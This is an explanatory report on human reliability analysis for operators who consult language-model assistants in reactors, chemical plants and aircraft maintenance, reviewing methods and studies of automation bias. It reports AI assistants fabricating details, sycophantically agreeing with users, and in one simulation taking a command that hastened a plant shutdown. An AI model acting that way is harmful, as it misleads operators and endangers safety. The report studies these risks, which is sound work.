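# Human reliability when operators consult language-model assistants in safety-critical work

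## What is human reliability analysis, and where does an assistant enter it?

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods that identify how people can fail at a task and estimate how likely each failure is. Engineers developed most of these methods for nuclear power, and analysts have since applied them to process plants, aviation and medicine. The methods took shape around control rooms where alarms sound, displays show pressures and levels, and the crew follows a written procedure step by step. Crews, clinicians and maintenance technicians have now begun to consult assistants, which are systems that use a large language model to answer questions in free text. An operator can describe the symptoms, ask what is wrong and get back a fluent answer that may be mistaken. Estimating how likely the operator then is to fail falls within HRA, but its methods have no settled way to do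 so.

### The broken tube

In a pressurised-water reactor, the water that cools the core is kept under enough pressure that it does not boil. It runs through thousands of narrow tubes inside the steam generators (a plant usually has two to four), while water outside the tubes boils into steam that drives the turbine. The tube walls keep the radioactive water separate from the steam side. When a tube ruptures, radioactive water flows into the steam side, which has relief valves that open to the air. If one of those valves fails to close again, radioactive water from the reactor has a direct path to the environment, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 67*.

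The crew has to recognise that a tube has ruptured, work out which generator it is in, and isolate that generator by shutting its steam and feedwater lines. It then cools the reactor with the intact generators and lowers the pressure until the leak stops. In a straightforward case the rupture is fairly easy to recognise, because radiation monitors on the steam side alarm early, the water level rises in one generator with no other likely cause, and the emergency procedures lead the crew to the right page.

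*International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011) compared how crews handled steam generator tube ruptures at the Halden research simulator in Norway with what separate teams of analysts, each using an HRA method, had predicted. Fourteen crews of three licensed operators took part. To make the diagnosis harder, the complex version added a steam line break at the same moment. The steam line isolation valves closed automatically, as they should, and the steam-side radiation indications failed without the crew's knowledge. The remaining symptoms fit a steam line break, and since one had occurred, the crew had good reason to diagnose it. A crew in that position might well type a question to an assistant, but the assistant would have the least information then, because the question would also lack the radiation reading.

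### From the tube to a number

An analyst first turns the story into a human failure event, which is a defined failure by a person or crew to take an action that a risk model requires. Here the event is that the crew fails to identify and isolate the ruptured generator in time. The analyst sets the time limit from the size of the leak and the harm at issue. The human error probability (HEP) is the estimated chance of this event in the given situation. A performance shaping factor (PSF) is a condition, such as stress, training or display quality, that raises or lowers the HEP. PSFs are also called performance-influencing factors in some methods.

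The HEP then goes into the plant's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that starts from something going wrong and branches at each system or human action needed in response. Park and Kim (2024), in *Identifying the dynamic effect of manual responses*, describe the typical output as a catalogue of accident scenarios, each combining system failures with human errors or late responses. A set of NRC slides describes PRA as covering the hardware and environmental contributions to risk and HRA as covering the human contribution, but in practice HRA is an input to PRA.

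Suppose a plant expects one tube rupture in 200 years of operation (an invented figure), or 0.005 a year, and the HEP for isolating the generator is 0.04. The sequence "tube ruptures, crew does not isolate" then has a frequency of 0.005 × 0.04 = 0.0002 a year, or about once in 5,000 years. Further branches lower the frequency, because other things must also fail before the core is damaged. If the true HEP is ten times larger, the frequency of every scenario that contains it is also ten times larger. Analysts cannot simply multiply the probabilities of successive crew failures, because a crew that has misread the event is more likely to get the next step wrong as well. They call this dependency and adjust for it.

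### SPAR-H, worked on the example

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Human Reliability Analysis) is about the simplest method in regular use. Gertman and colleagues described it in a 2005 NRC report, NUREG/CR-6883. The analyst classifies the task as diagnosis (working out what is happening) or action (carrying out a known step). Diagnosis starts from a nominal human error probability of 0.01 and action from 0.001. The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics and the human-machine interface, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating carries a multiplier of 1 for ordinary conditions, above 1 for adverse ones and below 1 for favourable ones.

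For the tube rupture, take stress as high (multiplier 2), complexity as moderate (multiplier 2) and everything else as ordinary:

$$\text{HEP} = 0.01 \times 2 \times 2 = 0.04$$

The diagnosis alone has a failure probability of 0.04, or one in 25. Closing the valves is an action, and applying the same two ratings gives 0.001 × 2 × 2 = 0.004, so the probability for the whole task is about 0.044. Nearly all of the risk comes from working out what has happened, which is also the part an operator would hand to an assistant.

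When three or more factors are adverse, plain multiplication can run past 1, which no probability can do. Extreme stress (5), high complexity (5) and a poor interface (10) would give 0.01 × 250 = 2.5. SPAR-H therefore applies a correction, in which NHEP is the nominal HEP and C is the product of all the multipliers:

$$\text{HEP} = \frac{\text{NHEP} \times C}{\text{NHEP} \times (C - 1) + 1}$$

The correction reduces 2.5 to 0.72. The formula multiplies the odds of failure by C instead of multiplying the probability, and odds can grow without limit while the probability stays under 1. The correction does not apply when there are only two adverse factors, so the estimate in that case remains 0.04.

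Available time affects the result far more than stress or complexity does. If the analyst judges that the crew has barely enough time, the multiplier is 10, which makes three factors adverse, and the corrected HEP is 0.4 / 1.39, or about 0.29. If the analyst judges that the crew has more than twice the time it needs, and more than half an hour, the multiplier is 0.01 and the HEP drops to 0.0004. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 700, although the crew, the stress and the broken tube are the same in both cases. Some critics doubt that such numbers mean much at all. None of the eight factors covers advice from a machine, so an analyst who wants SPAR-H to cover an assistant has to broaden one of them or add a ninth.

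### IDHEAS-ECA and ATHEANA

A more recent method is the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (NUREG-2256), published in October 2022. It is based on the general framework in the NRC's *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*, published the year before. NRC staff wrote IDHEAS-ECA because HRA had spread to situations that the older methods did not cover, such as the use of portable emergency equipment. They use its HEPs when they review changes to a plant's licence, study operating events and judge how serious an inspection finding is.

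The analyst breaks the human action into critical tasks, any one of which is enough to sink the whole action if it fails, and then asks which of five mental functions each task demands. On the tube rupture they look like this:

- Detection is noticing cues or gathering information: an operator hears the radiation alarm and sees the level rising in one generator.
- Understanding is fitting the pieces to a mental model of the plant, and concluding that a tube has ruptured and in which generator.
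- Decision-making covers choosing strategies, planning and weighing options, such as whether to isolate now or wait for a sample to confirm.
- Action execution is closing the valves.
- Interteam coordination is the exchange between the control room and, say, a field operator who has to shut one valve by hand.

Failure of a function is a cognitive failure mode, and each mode gets its own HEP. Twenty performance-influencing factors, grouped under environment, system, personnel and task, describe the conditions. Three of them (how familiar the scenario is, whether information is available and reliable, and how complex the task is) supply base HEPs, and the rest act as weights on those. The analyst combines the failure modes into a probability P<sub>c</sub>. A second probability, P<sub>t</sub>, covers a crew that does everything right and too slowly. To get it the analyst estimates the time available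 and the time required, both as spreads of possible values, and works out how often the second exceeds the first. Then:

$$\text{HEP} = 1 - (1 - P_c)(1 - P_t)$$

With P<sub>c</sub> at 0.04, borrowed from the SPAR-H example, and an invented P<sub>t</sub> of 0.01, the result is 0.0496.

An assistant can change both terms. A wrong answer affects P<sub>c</sub>, mostly through understanding, because an operator who asks "what is wrong?" is asking for the diagnosis itself. The minutes the operator spends typing, reading and arguing over the answer add to the time required, and any time a good answer saves reduces it. The assistant's failures do not belong under interteam coordination, because the NRC confines that function to interactions between teams of personnel. The method's stated scope includes analogue and digital control rooms, and its developers call it technology neutral. That description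 fits the five functions, but it less clearly fits the error data behind the base HEPs, which come from people using the tools available at the time.

ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), also an NRC method, is based on the idea of an error-forcing context, a combination of plant conditions and performance shaping factors that makes a particular mistake likely even for a competent crew. The masked tube rupture is a fair example. Analysts search for such contexts, then ask experts to judge how probable the error is in each.

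### What the assistant does

A large language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of one. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting it until it gives high probability to the piece that actually came next, and then train it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers. To write a reply, the software picks one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the computation hundreds of times. The choice of each piece usually involves chance, which is one reason the same version of an assistant can answer the same question differently on two occasions, a difference called run-to-run variability.

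This procedure does not look up facts. When the training text covers a point many times, the most probable continuation is usually true. But one plant's valve number or a recently revised setpoint may appear in that text once or never. The network still assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, so it can produce a well-formed valve number that belongs to no valve. A statement like this, with no basis in the assistant's sources or in fact, is a fabrication, which many writers call a hallucination. Developers can train a model to answer "I don't know", but raters who prefer confident answers discourage this.

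A retrieval-augmented assistant is meant to close the gap by fetching documents before it answers. Software splits the plant's procedures and manuals into passages, finds those that most resemble the question, and gives them to the model with the question so that it can write an answer that cites them. This helps with the valve number if the search finds the right passage in the current revision. The model can still fabricate, because it generates text by the same process as before and can cite a real passage for a claim the passage does not contain.

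An assistant's answer can also be accurate but leave out something the crew needs. It might name the right generator and the right procedure but not mention that the steam line to a turbine-driven pump must also be closed. This failure by the assistant needs its own name because HRA already uses "omission" for an operator's failure to take a required action. Analysts also use language models to draft reliability analyses, but this report is about operators who take a model's advice.

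### Errors, and two ways to count reliance

An operator makes an omission error by failing to do something needed, such as isolating a generator before the deadline, and a commission error by doing something wrong, such as isolating generator A when the leak is in generator B. The commission error is worse here because the crew loses a healthy generator while the leaking one stays open. It is also harder to model. A risk assessment already has a branch for whether the crew isolates the generator, which covers the omission, but a commission error can put the plant in a state that has no branch. The NRC listed the treatment of errors of commission among the areas in which IDHEAS-G needed further research. An assistant that confidently names the wrong generator can lead the crew to make this kind of error.

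Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking for oneself. Whether this habit causes harm depends on the advice. An operator who accepts a correct answer without checking it shows automation bias but makes no error. Fixation and sycophancy are related problems that start with the human. In fixation, an operator keeps to a mistaken diagnosis despite contrary evidence, as a crew might with the steam line break. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe.

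To measure how people use advice, experimenters often ask a person for an answer, show the assistant's answer, and ask again. Two ratios then separate useful trust from harmful trust. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the assistant's answer, out of those where the person was wrong and the assistant right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept the right answer, out of those where the person was right and the assistant wrong. Take an invented experiment with 200 cases:

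| Person's first answer | Assistant's answer | Cases | Person's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90 | All stay right |
| Wrong | Right | 60 | 42 switch to the right answer |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 18 keep the right answer, 12 give it up |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | All stay wrong |

Relative AI reliance is 42/60, or 70%, and relative self-reliance is 18/30, or 60%. The people were right in 120 cases alone and 150 with the assistant, but the assistant by itself was also right in 150. Taking the better answer every time would have given 180. In 12 cases, someone who had the right answer finished with the wrong one. These cases matter most to a reliability analyst because they are failures that the assistant added.

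Both ratios can be calculated only if people give an initial answer before seeing the assistant's. A crew that consults the assistant before forming a view has no such answer. An experiment that makes people commit to a diagnosis first may well protect them a little from the effect it is meant to measure.

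## Which assistants are being built for control rooms, process plants and aircraft maintenance, and what has been tested?

Engineers have published a good deal about assistants for reactors, chemical plants and aircraft hangars. Most of this work is about what the software produces, and much less is about what people do with it. How much this matters depends partly on where in the plant the assistant is used.

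### Inside and outside the control loop

In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) sorts AI tools for nuclear plants by their relation to the control loop, which he defines as the functions that directly influence the state of the plant in real time. The loop includes the human operators, the safety systems that shut the plant down, and the automatic controllers that, for example, keep a tank at a set level. An assistant that filters alarms or suggests a diagnosis to the crew is inside the loop, because the crew acts on its output during the event.

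Assistants for maintenance planning, design work and reviews of past events are used outside the control room, mostly by system engineers. These engineers do not run the plant minute by minute and have time to check an answer, so Bye expects human oversight to be easier. Regulators also ask less of off-line tools, and plants adopt them sooner.

Whether a program is off-line or in the loop depends on how the plant uses it. A program that searches thousands of event reports is an off-line tool while engineers use it to look for improvements. If the plant connects it to a display that advises the crew, it is in the loop, and Bye argues that regulators should then treat it like any other control-room advice.

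A tool outside the loop can still cause harm. Suppose a technician has serviced a standby pump that the crew would need after a tube rupture. The technician asks an assistant for the steps to return the pump to service, and the answer leaves out reopening a valve. Because the pump is idle, no alarm sounds, and the fault goes unnoticed until somebody tests the pump or the crew needs it in an emergency. Bye calls such faults latent failures, and risk analysts class them as type A.

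An example with invented numbers shows how they enter a risk model. Suppose the technician leaves the valve shut after 0.3% of services, the plant services the pump once a year, and a test three months later would reveal the mistake. The pump is then unavailable for 0.003 × 0.25 = 0.00075 of the time. Plants install a second pump for this reason. If another technician services that one and errs independently, both valves are left shut after 0.003 × 0.003 of paired services, or about one in 110,000. But if both technicians ask the same assistant and get the answer with the missing step, the probability of a double fault rises towards 0.003, about 300 times higher. Bye asks whether AI will bring common-cause failures (one cause that disables several components at once) that analysts have not thought of. This one is easy to foresee, but its probability is harder to estimate.

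### Assistants for reactors

Lee, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance*, designed an agent to help operators with a range of tasks in a reactor simulator. An agent is a language model that can trigger actions in other software as well as write text, usually through a technique called function calling. *LLM-Based Integrated Control Agent System for Nuclear Reactor*, a conference paper by members of the same team (Lee, Kim and Yu, 2025), lists function calling among its keywords.

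In a typical function-calling setup, the developers write a set of small programs, for example one that reads a pressure and one that changes a power setpoint, and give the model a description of each. When the operator types a request, the model writes the name of a function and its input values, and ordinary software runs that function on the simulator. The result goes back into the model's input, and the model either calls another function or writes a reply to the operator.

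The reply the operator reads therefore depends on several earlier steps that can each fail separately. The model can call the wrong function, pass the wrong value to the right function, or misdescribe a correct reading. Unless the interface displays the function calls, the operator sees only the reply and cannot tell which of these errors occurred.

Other projects differ in how much authority they give the model. *Operator Assistance Framework for Heat Pipe Cooled Microreactor using Domain-Specific Language Model* (Jin and Bang, 2026) proposes support for a human operator. *Development of an Autonomous Reactor Operation LLM Agent for Real-Time Detection* (Han, Yu and Kim, 2025) aims for an agent that detects trouble in a small reactor and acts to mitigate it without waiting for a person.

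AROMA-GPT, from Texas A&M University, is one of the more ambitious designs. Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026) describes it as an agent for supervising and controlling advanced reactors. This describes its purpose rather than a test result. The same article quotes one of the researchers on a sister project, an assistant that reads regulatory documents, as saying that "you just need to verify" what it finds. That is reasonable for someone with time and the source documents, but an operator in the middle of an event has neither. Human reliability analysis would have to quantify how reliably operators can verify the assistant's output.

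Argonne National Laboratory's system uses a physics-based program to diagnose faults and a language model to explain the diagnosis. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, connected GPT-4 to PRO-AID, a program containing equations for how the healthy plant behaves, such as the heat balance across a heat exchanger. PRO-AID puts the sensor readings into each equation and calculates the difference between the two sides, called a residual. In a healthy plant the residuals stay at zero apart from noise. A fault moves some of them away from zero but not others, and PRO-AID uses this pattern to identify the fault. GPT-4 receives the list of sensors, possible faults and residuals along with the current pattern, and the operator can then ask it any question.

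Researchers tested fault diagnosis with GPT-4 on the purification loop of the Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop, Argonne's liquid-sodium facility. Staff added a false 10 °C to one thermocouple's reading. About a minute later five residuals had moved, a combination that fits only a fault in that thermocouple. GPT-4 named the right fault, listed the sensors involved and explained why the other candidates did not match.

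GPT-4 gave a more troubling reply about a healthy thermocouple nearby. It said the sensor's readings were growing less consistent and its frequency spectrum less uniform, then concluded that the sensor was working normally. The conclusion was correct, but the reasons suggested a fault and resembled those it had given for the faulty sensor. An operator who checked the reasoning might have rejected the correct answer.

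The demonstration covered one injected fault and did not measure operator performance. In Argonne National Laboratory's own description of PRO-AID, a maintenance engineer asks the questions, whereas in the 2024 paper an operator does, so the same tool could fall into either of Bye's categories. Argonne also reports tests on light-water reactors.

*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) and *NuHF-Claw* both make larger claims about operators. The testbed paper gave GPT-4o live temperatures, pressures and flows from a test rig, plus predictions from a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the equipment. In a start-up from idle to power, GPT-4o recommended 5% steps with 30-second holds and a pause at 80% rod position. The paper concludes that such a system can improve operators' decisions. The guidance looks sensible, but whether it improves those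 decisions has to be measured separately.

Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) put HRA inside the assistant in *NuHF-Claw*. Their system, built at Tsinghua University around a simulator of a gas-cooled reactor, maps written procedures onto the control-room screens. It also runs a computer model of the operator's thinking to predict delay and confusion, and calculates the cognitive failure probability P<sub>c</sub> along the lines of IDHEAS-ECA. If the risk passes a threshold, the software restricts what it will do on its own and requires human approval. They report that in simulator experiments it anticipated operators' lapses and constrained unsafe recommendations. Since IDHEAS-ECA's error data predate such assistants, the risk check may be least accurate for the situation that the assistant itself creates.

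*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) tests models without human operators, both with and without extra training and document retrieval. A good score on the exam shows that a model can answer a well-posed question, but the crew in the masked tube rupture could not have asked one.

### Language models on top of diagnostic software

In a process plant, as at Argonne, the assistant will often sit on top of older diagnostic software. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) measured how that arrangement affects the diagnosis. The main test used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used for decades to compare fault-detection methods. Kim gave seven current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, a numerical summary of the plant's 52 variables from 150 runs, 25 of normal operation and 25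 of each of five faults.

Each model diagnosed every run three times. The first two prompts were identical, and the third added one sentence giving the diagnosis of a specialist program, a simple statistical classifier trained on other runs. Repeating the first prompt showed how much a model's answers varied without advice, so that Kim could separate this variation from the effect of the advice.

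Alone, the models were right 64.67% of the time. With the specialist's diagnosis in front of them they reached 77.43%, a large gain. But the specialist by itself scored 83.33%. Anyone who read its output directly would have done about six percentage points better than someone who read the language model's version (the 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 12 points). Kim's counts over all seven models give this breakdown:

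| Right without help from the other | Cases | Combined answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 580 | 571 |
| Specialist only | 295 | 155 |
| Language model only | 99 | 84 |
| Neither | 76 | 3 |

Most of the loss comes from the second row. The models ignored a correct specialist in 140 cases and abandoned their own correct answer in 15. Kim applies to the models the two reliance ratios that experimenters use on people, and reports relative AI reliance of 53% and relative self-reliance of 85%.

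Some models were far from the averages. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97% of the specialist's corrections but kept only a quarter of its own right answers when the specialist was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all of its right answers but accepted none of the corrections. No model reached 80% on both measures.

Changing the prompt reduced one kind of error but increased another. When Kim instructed the models to weigh both sources and defer to neither, they gave up fewer right answers (6) but ignored more corrections (161). When the prompt also contained the model's own earlier diagnosis, it gave up no right answers but ignored 215 corrections, which would be called fixation in a human operator, and accuracy dropped to 72.2%.

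Kim chose a specialist program that made enough mistakes to be worth studying, so with another plant's software a language model might have less accuracy to lose or less room to improve it. The results on bearing-vibration data were also less clear. Of 22 comparisons, one clearly favoured the combination, three clearly favoured the better single source, and the other 18 were inconclusive. No people took part. The result still matters for control-room design, because a crew that sees only the assistant's sentence cannot know that a more accurate program disagreed with it. Displaying the specialist program's output next to the sentence would be a small change.

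In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) let models act on a simulated plant, whereas Kim's models only gave labels. The plant turns isopropanol into acetone and separates the product in a distillation column. It has 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions that the models cannot bypass. Each of the 20 scenarios contains one to three faults, such as a tripped pump, a leak or a pressure sensor that gives false readings. Without intervention, the plant shuts down in 18 of the 20.

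When monitoring software detects a fault, the model proposes a command, for example to start the spare pump, and a check decides whether the command goes through. The researchers compared five kinds of check:

- none, beyond whether the plant can execute the command;
- a second call to the same model, which acts as judge;
- a simulation of the next 30 minutes;
- fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure;
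- the same rules plus a simulation.

Each combination ran once per scenario, 500 runs in all. The cells give the number of scenarios, out of 20, in which the plant stopped:

| Model | No check | Judge | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, new decision every 5 minutes | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions on new events only | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
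| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Almost all of these did better than taking no action. Rules greatly improved the weakest model's results, while having a model judge its own proposals helped little and sometimes made results worse. Each cell is a single run, so differences of one or two stops are not meaningful. All four models are also far smaller than the strongest ones of 2026.

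Individual runs are more useful for reliability work. In one scenario, the drum that collects condensed liquid at the top of the column was leaking. With no check in place, GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's level setpoint, which made the controller draw out even more liquid. The plant stopped at about 23 minutes; without intervention, it would have run until about 46. An operator who followed that advice would have made a commission error, and a plausible one, because the command concerned the right piece of equipment.

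The simulation also paused while the model worked. Mistral 7B with the simulation check took an average of 405 seconds per decision. When the pump that returns liquid to the column trips, the plant shuts down in about the same time, seven minutes, if no one intervenes. Advice this slow could push IDHEAS-ECA's P<sub>t</sub>, the probability that the crew acts too late, close to 1 even if the advice were perfect.

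For four scenarios in which the condenser lost its cooling, the researchers searched the permitted single actions and found none that would keep the plant within its limits, so the right advice is to escalate. *OperAItor* does not test whether a person would follow that advice, because the commands go straight to the plant and the only operator is a simulated one who resets the safety functions afterwards. The same laboratory's earlier study, *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), also ran entirely in simulation, with a fallback that takes over if the models find no acceptable plan in time.

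### Aircraft maintenance

Aircraft technicians work off-line in Bye's sense, although often against a departure time, and latent faults from their work can still be present when the aircraft flies. Most assistants built for them start by helping them find the right page of the manual. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (2026) cites an estimate that technicians spend 20 to 40% of their time looking for information in the maintenance manual. Keyword search returns long lists that they must sort by hand, and some technicians start the job without having read the manual fully. The researchers built a retrieval-augmented assistant for the manual of the Cessna 172, a common light aircraft. Earlier systems relied mostly on text, but this one also handles other content.

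The follow-up, *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* (2026), moves from finding the relevant passage to suggesting the tool for the job. The model infers which tool is needed, and a slightly wrong one may fit well enough to be used, whereas a technician shown the wrong page of the manufacturer's manual can usually tell that it is wrong.

*CAMB* (2025), a benchmark for civil aviation maintenance, tests language models without technicians. Such scores help a developer choose a model, but they do not show how an assistant would affect technicians who already skip the manual. Quick answers might bring them back to the documented procedure or give them a reason never to open it. Finding out would require observing working technicians on real or mocked-up jobs, preferably including some where the assistant retrieves the wrong revision.

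### People using an assistant

The closest studies with human participants come from other fields. Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026), in *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, had 13 people at Oklahoma State University play a rescue game while a camera below the screen tracked their eyes. Players could see only nearby squares as they moved through rooms and corridors, avoiding fire, finding keys to locked doors and picking up victims whose health was running down. They gained 10 points for a healthy victim, and lost 10 for a decoy and 20 for a dead victim. Everyone played three trials of up to 15 minutes in random order, two with an assistant and one without. Pressing a key brought up short directions in the style of a radio call and showed the victims' health for five seconds.

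With the assistant, players scored higher and rescued more victims per step, but they did not rescue significantly more victims in total. They also spent less time fixating on the game (a coefficient of −0.18 in the statistical model) and more time fixating on the chat panel (+0.09). The drop in fixation time on the game was much smaller, about −0.07, among players whom the researchers classed as experts. The researchers conclude that experts kept checking the advice against the scene, while novices relied on it.

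That reading needs some care because the "experts" had no rescue experience. A clustering algorithm put them in that group because they did better on two laboratory tests of attention. The assistant also revealed health values that players could not otherwise see, so the extra information may have raised scores more than the advice did. The researchers left tests of incorrect advice to future work, so the study cannot show whether the experts' checking would have caught errors.

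The shift in gaze is the useful finding for HRA. Reading the advice took people's eyes off the scene even though nobody had planted any errors. In a control room, that would impair detection even if the assistant were perfect.

Hu and Ash (2026), in *Chat Debugging*, studied a task closer to a technician's job. In a 30-minute practical exam in 2025, third-year engineering students at the same university each had to write down a faulty analogue circuit's symptoms, root cause and possible fixes, then demonstrate a repair. Students could ask to use a publicly available chatbot, provided they handed over the full conversation afterwards. The researchers then sorted the conversations of consenting students by theme.

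In the study, the chatbots knew a lot about circuits and made sensible suggestions, but they reasoned poorly about pictures of physical circuits and sounded more confident than they had reason to be. The students had gaps in basic concepts and critical thinking. A chatbot cannot touch the board or take a measurement, so it depends on what the student reports. A student who misunderstands the circuit may report the wrong things, and is also less able to notice when the chatbot's answer is wrong.

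Hu and Ash give no rate that could be used in an error estimate. Students chose whether to use a chatbot, so users' results would not be comparable with non-users' anyway, and the researchers postponed a combined analysis with the exam data. An earlier work-in-progress paper, *WIP* (2026), relied on one student's debugging time and his own rating of his confidence, and reported that the chatbot raised his confidence. There is no record of whether he was also right more often, so the added confidence may or may not have been justified.

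### GAINE and the missing tests

Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, offer a grid for deciding which tests a nuclear language model needs. The group works at Idaho National Laboratory and has long experience with control-room evaluations. The columns are four phases in a system's life: preparing the data, developing the model, deploying it and monitoring it. The rows are three kinds of evaluation. Verification checks whether the developers built the system correctly, validation checks whether it works as intended, and benchmarking compares it with other models or earlier versions. Each of the twelve cells is divided into automated and human evaluation.

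In most boxes in the human half of the grid, people act as graders. Experts review the training data, rate answers or compare two models side by side. People use the system for their own work in only a few boxes. Before or at deployment, these boxes cover user acceptance and workflow testing, and a comparative study with humans in the loop. Later, they cover periodic audits of how people work with the system and a long-term assessment of its effect on the organisation.

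GAINE was developed from GONUKE, the laboratory's framework for control rooms. Validation in GONUKE means a study that records how users perform, but in GAINE it means evaluating the model, so an HRA analyst has to look for user performance in other parts of the framework.

Idaho's own example is MIRACLE, a small language model trained on nuclear material, which the laboratory has adapted for the off-line task of finding and summarising documents in the NRC's public archive. The evaluators checked how the system categorised documents and whether it completed different kinds of query correctly, compared versions of it for accuracy and usefulness, and studied users' trust. But trust is an attitude, and Bye points out that a user can trust a system that gives wrong answers or distrust one that is always right. To estimate error, an analyst needs to know what users did with the wrong answers.

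On the same grid, Kim's comparison and *OperAItor* are automated benchmarks. The search-and-rescue game is a human comparative study, which is the right form, but it tested students in a familiar setting instead of a plant. GAINE names families of tests and leaves specific methods to later guidance, so none of its categories requires testers to put a deliberate mistake in the assistant's answers. A developer could complete every category using only sessions in which the assistant happened to be right.

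HRA most needs a test that puts licensed crews in a full simulator, gives some of them free-text advice that is deliberately wrong at chosen points, and counts how often they act on the wrong advice, as trials with clinicians have begun to do. Argonne's demonstration, Kim's comparison and *OperAItor* did not involve operators making decisions. Oveisi and Manjunatha did not deliberately include wrong advice, and Hu and Ash did not count how often students followed wrong advice.

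Bye suggests a similar design for a different purpose. In what he calls a wild idea, an assistant would mix good and bad advice at random so that operators have to stay alert. A regulator would be unlikely to allow that in a working plant, but in a simulator the same assistant would supply the missing count.

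## How does a free-text answer differ from an alarm or a fixed recommendation?

An alarm compares one measurement with a fixed threshold and is either on or off. Engineers can therefore measure its hit rate, which is the share of real faults for which it sounds, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of fault-free checks on which it sounds. Neither rate applies to an assistant's free-text answer, because the answer isn't simply on or off.

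### The arithmetic of an alarm

Take an invented alarm that checks the vibration of a cooling-water pump once a shift. Its hit rate is 95% and its false-alarm rate is 1%. In 10,000 checks the pump has a bearing fault on 10, so the alarm sounds for 9.5 of the faults on average. It also sounds on 1% of the 9,990 healthy checks, or about 100 times. Only about 9% of its alarms are true. In general, with H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate and p for the share of checks on which a fault is present:

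$$\text{share of true alarms} = \frac{pH}{pH + (1-p)F}$$

If an older pump had a fault on 100 of the 10,000 checks, the same alarm would be right 49% of the times it sounded. A crew that learns to ignore this alarm on a new pump may be responding sensibly to how rarely new pumps fail.

Signal detection theory explains what the designer can do about it. Vibration readings from a healthy pump scatter around one average and readings from a faulty pump around a higher one, and the two spreads overlap. The threshold is a cut through the overlap. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), and it follows from the two rates:

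$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the pump, d′ is 1.64 + 2.33, or about 4. Moving the threshold does not change d′, but it reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. If the designer cuts false alarms to 0.1%, the hit rate drops to 81%. About 45% of alarms are then true, and the crew gets no warning of about two in ten faults.

The threshold matters as much for newer software. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) describes a machine-learning detector for blood samples labelled with the wrong patient's name. In a simulation where such mix-ups were rare, the share of flags that were correct ranged from 0.01 to 0.67, depending on the threshold.

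### Fixed recommendations

Diagnostic software that offers one category from a short list is closer to a language-model assistant than an alarm is. Researchers can still mark each output right or wrong, and can deliberately include wrong ones to see how people respond.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how 27 radiologists responded to fixed recommendations. Each read 50 mammograms and assigned a BI-RADS category, a standard code for what a breast image shows, while a supposed AI system displayed a suggested category. The first ten suggestions were all right, and the researchers made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very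 experienced readers.

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. That group included only five of the 27 readers and averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

An analyst can use these figures to estimate error rates. If a real tool suggested the wrong category in 5% of cases, a very experienced reader would err with probability 0.05 × 0.545 + 0.95 × 0.177 = 0.195, of which 0.027 comes from the cases with wrong suggestions. This assumes readers would follow a tool that is wrong in 5% of cases as often as one that is wrong in 30%, and they may well follow the more accurate tool more often. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how the same readers would have done alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation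 or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats simulated reading experiments in general as a source of hypotheses.

A study with an unaided comparison found a smaller but similar effect. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, compared with 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers' ratings did not change.

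An aid can also mislead by marking nothing. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, covers an experiment in which the AI missed cancers. Readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

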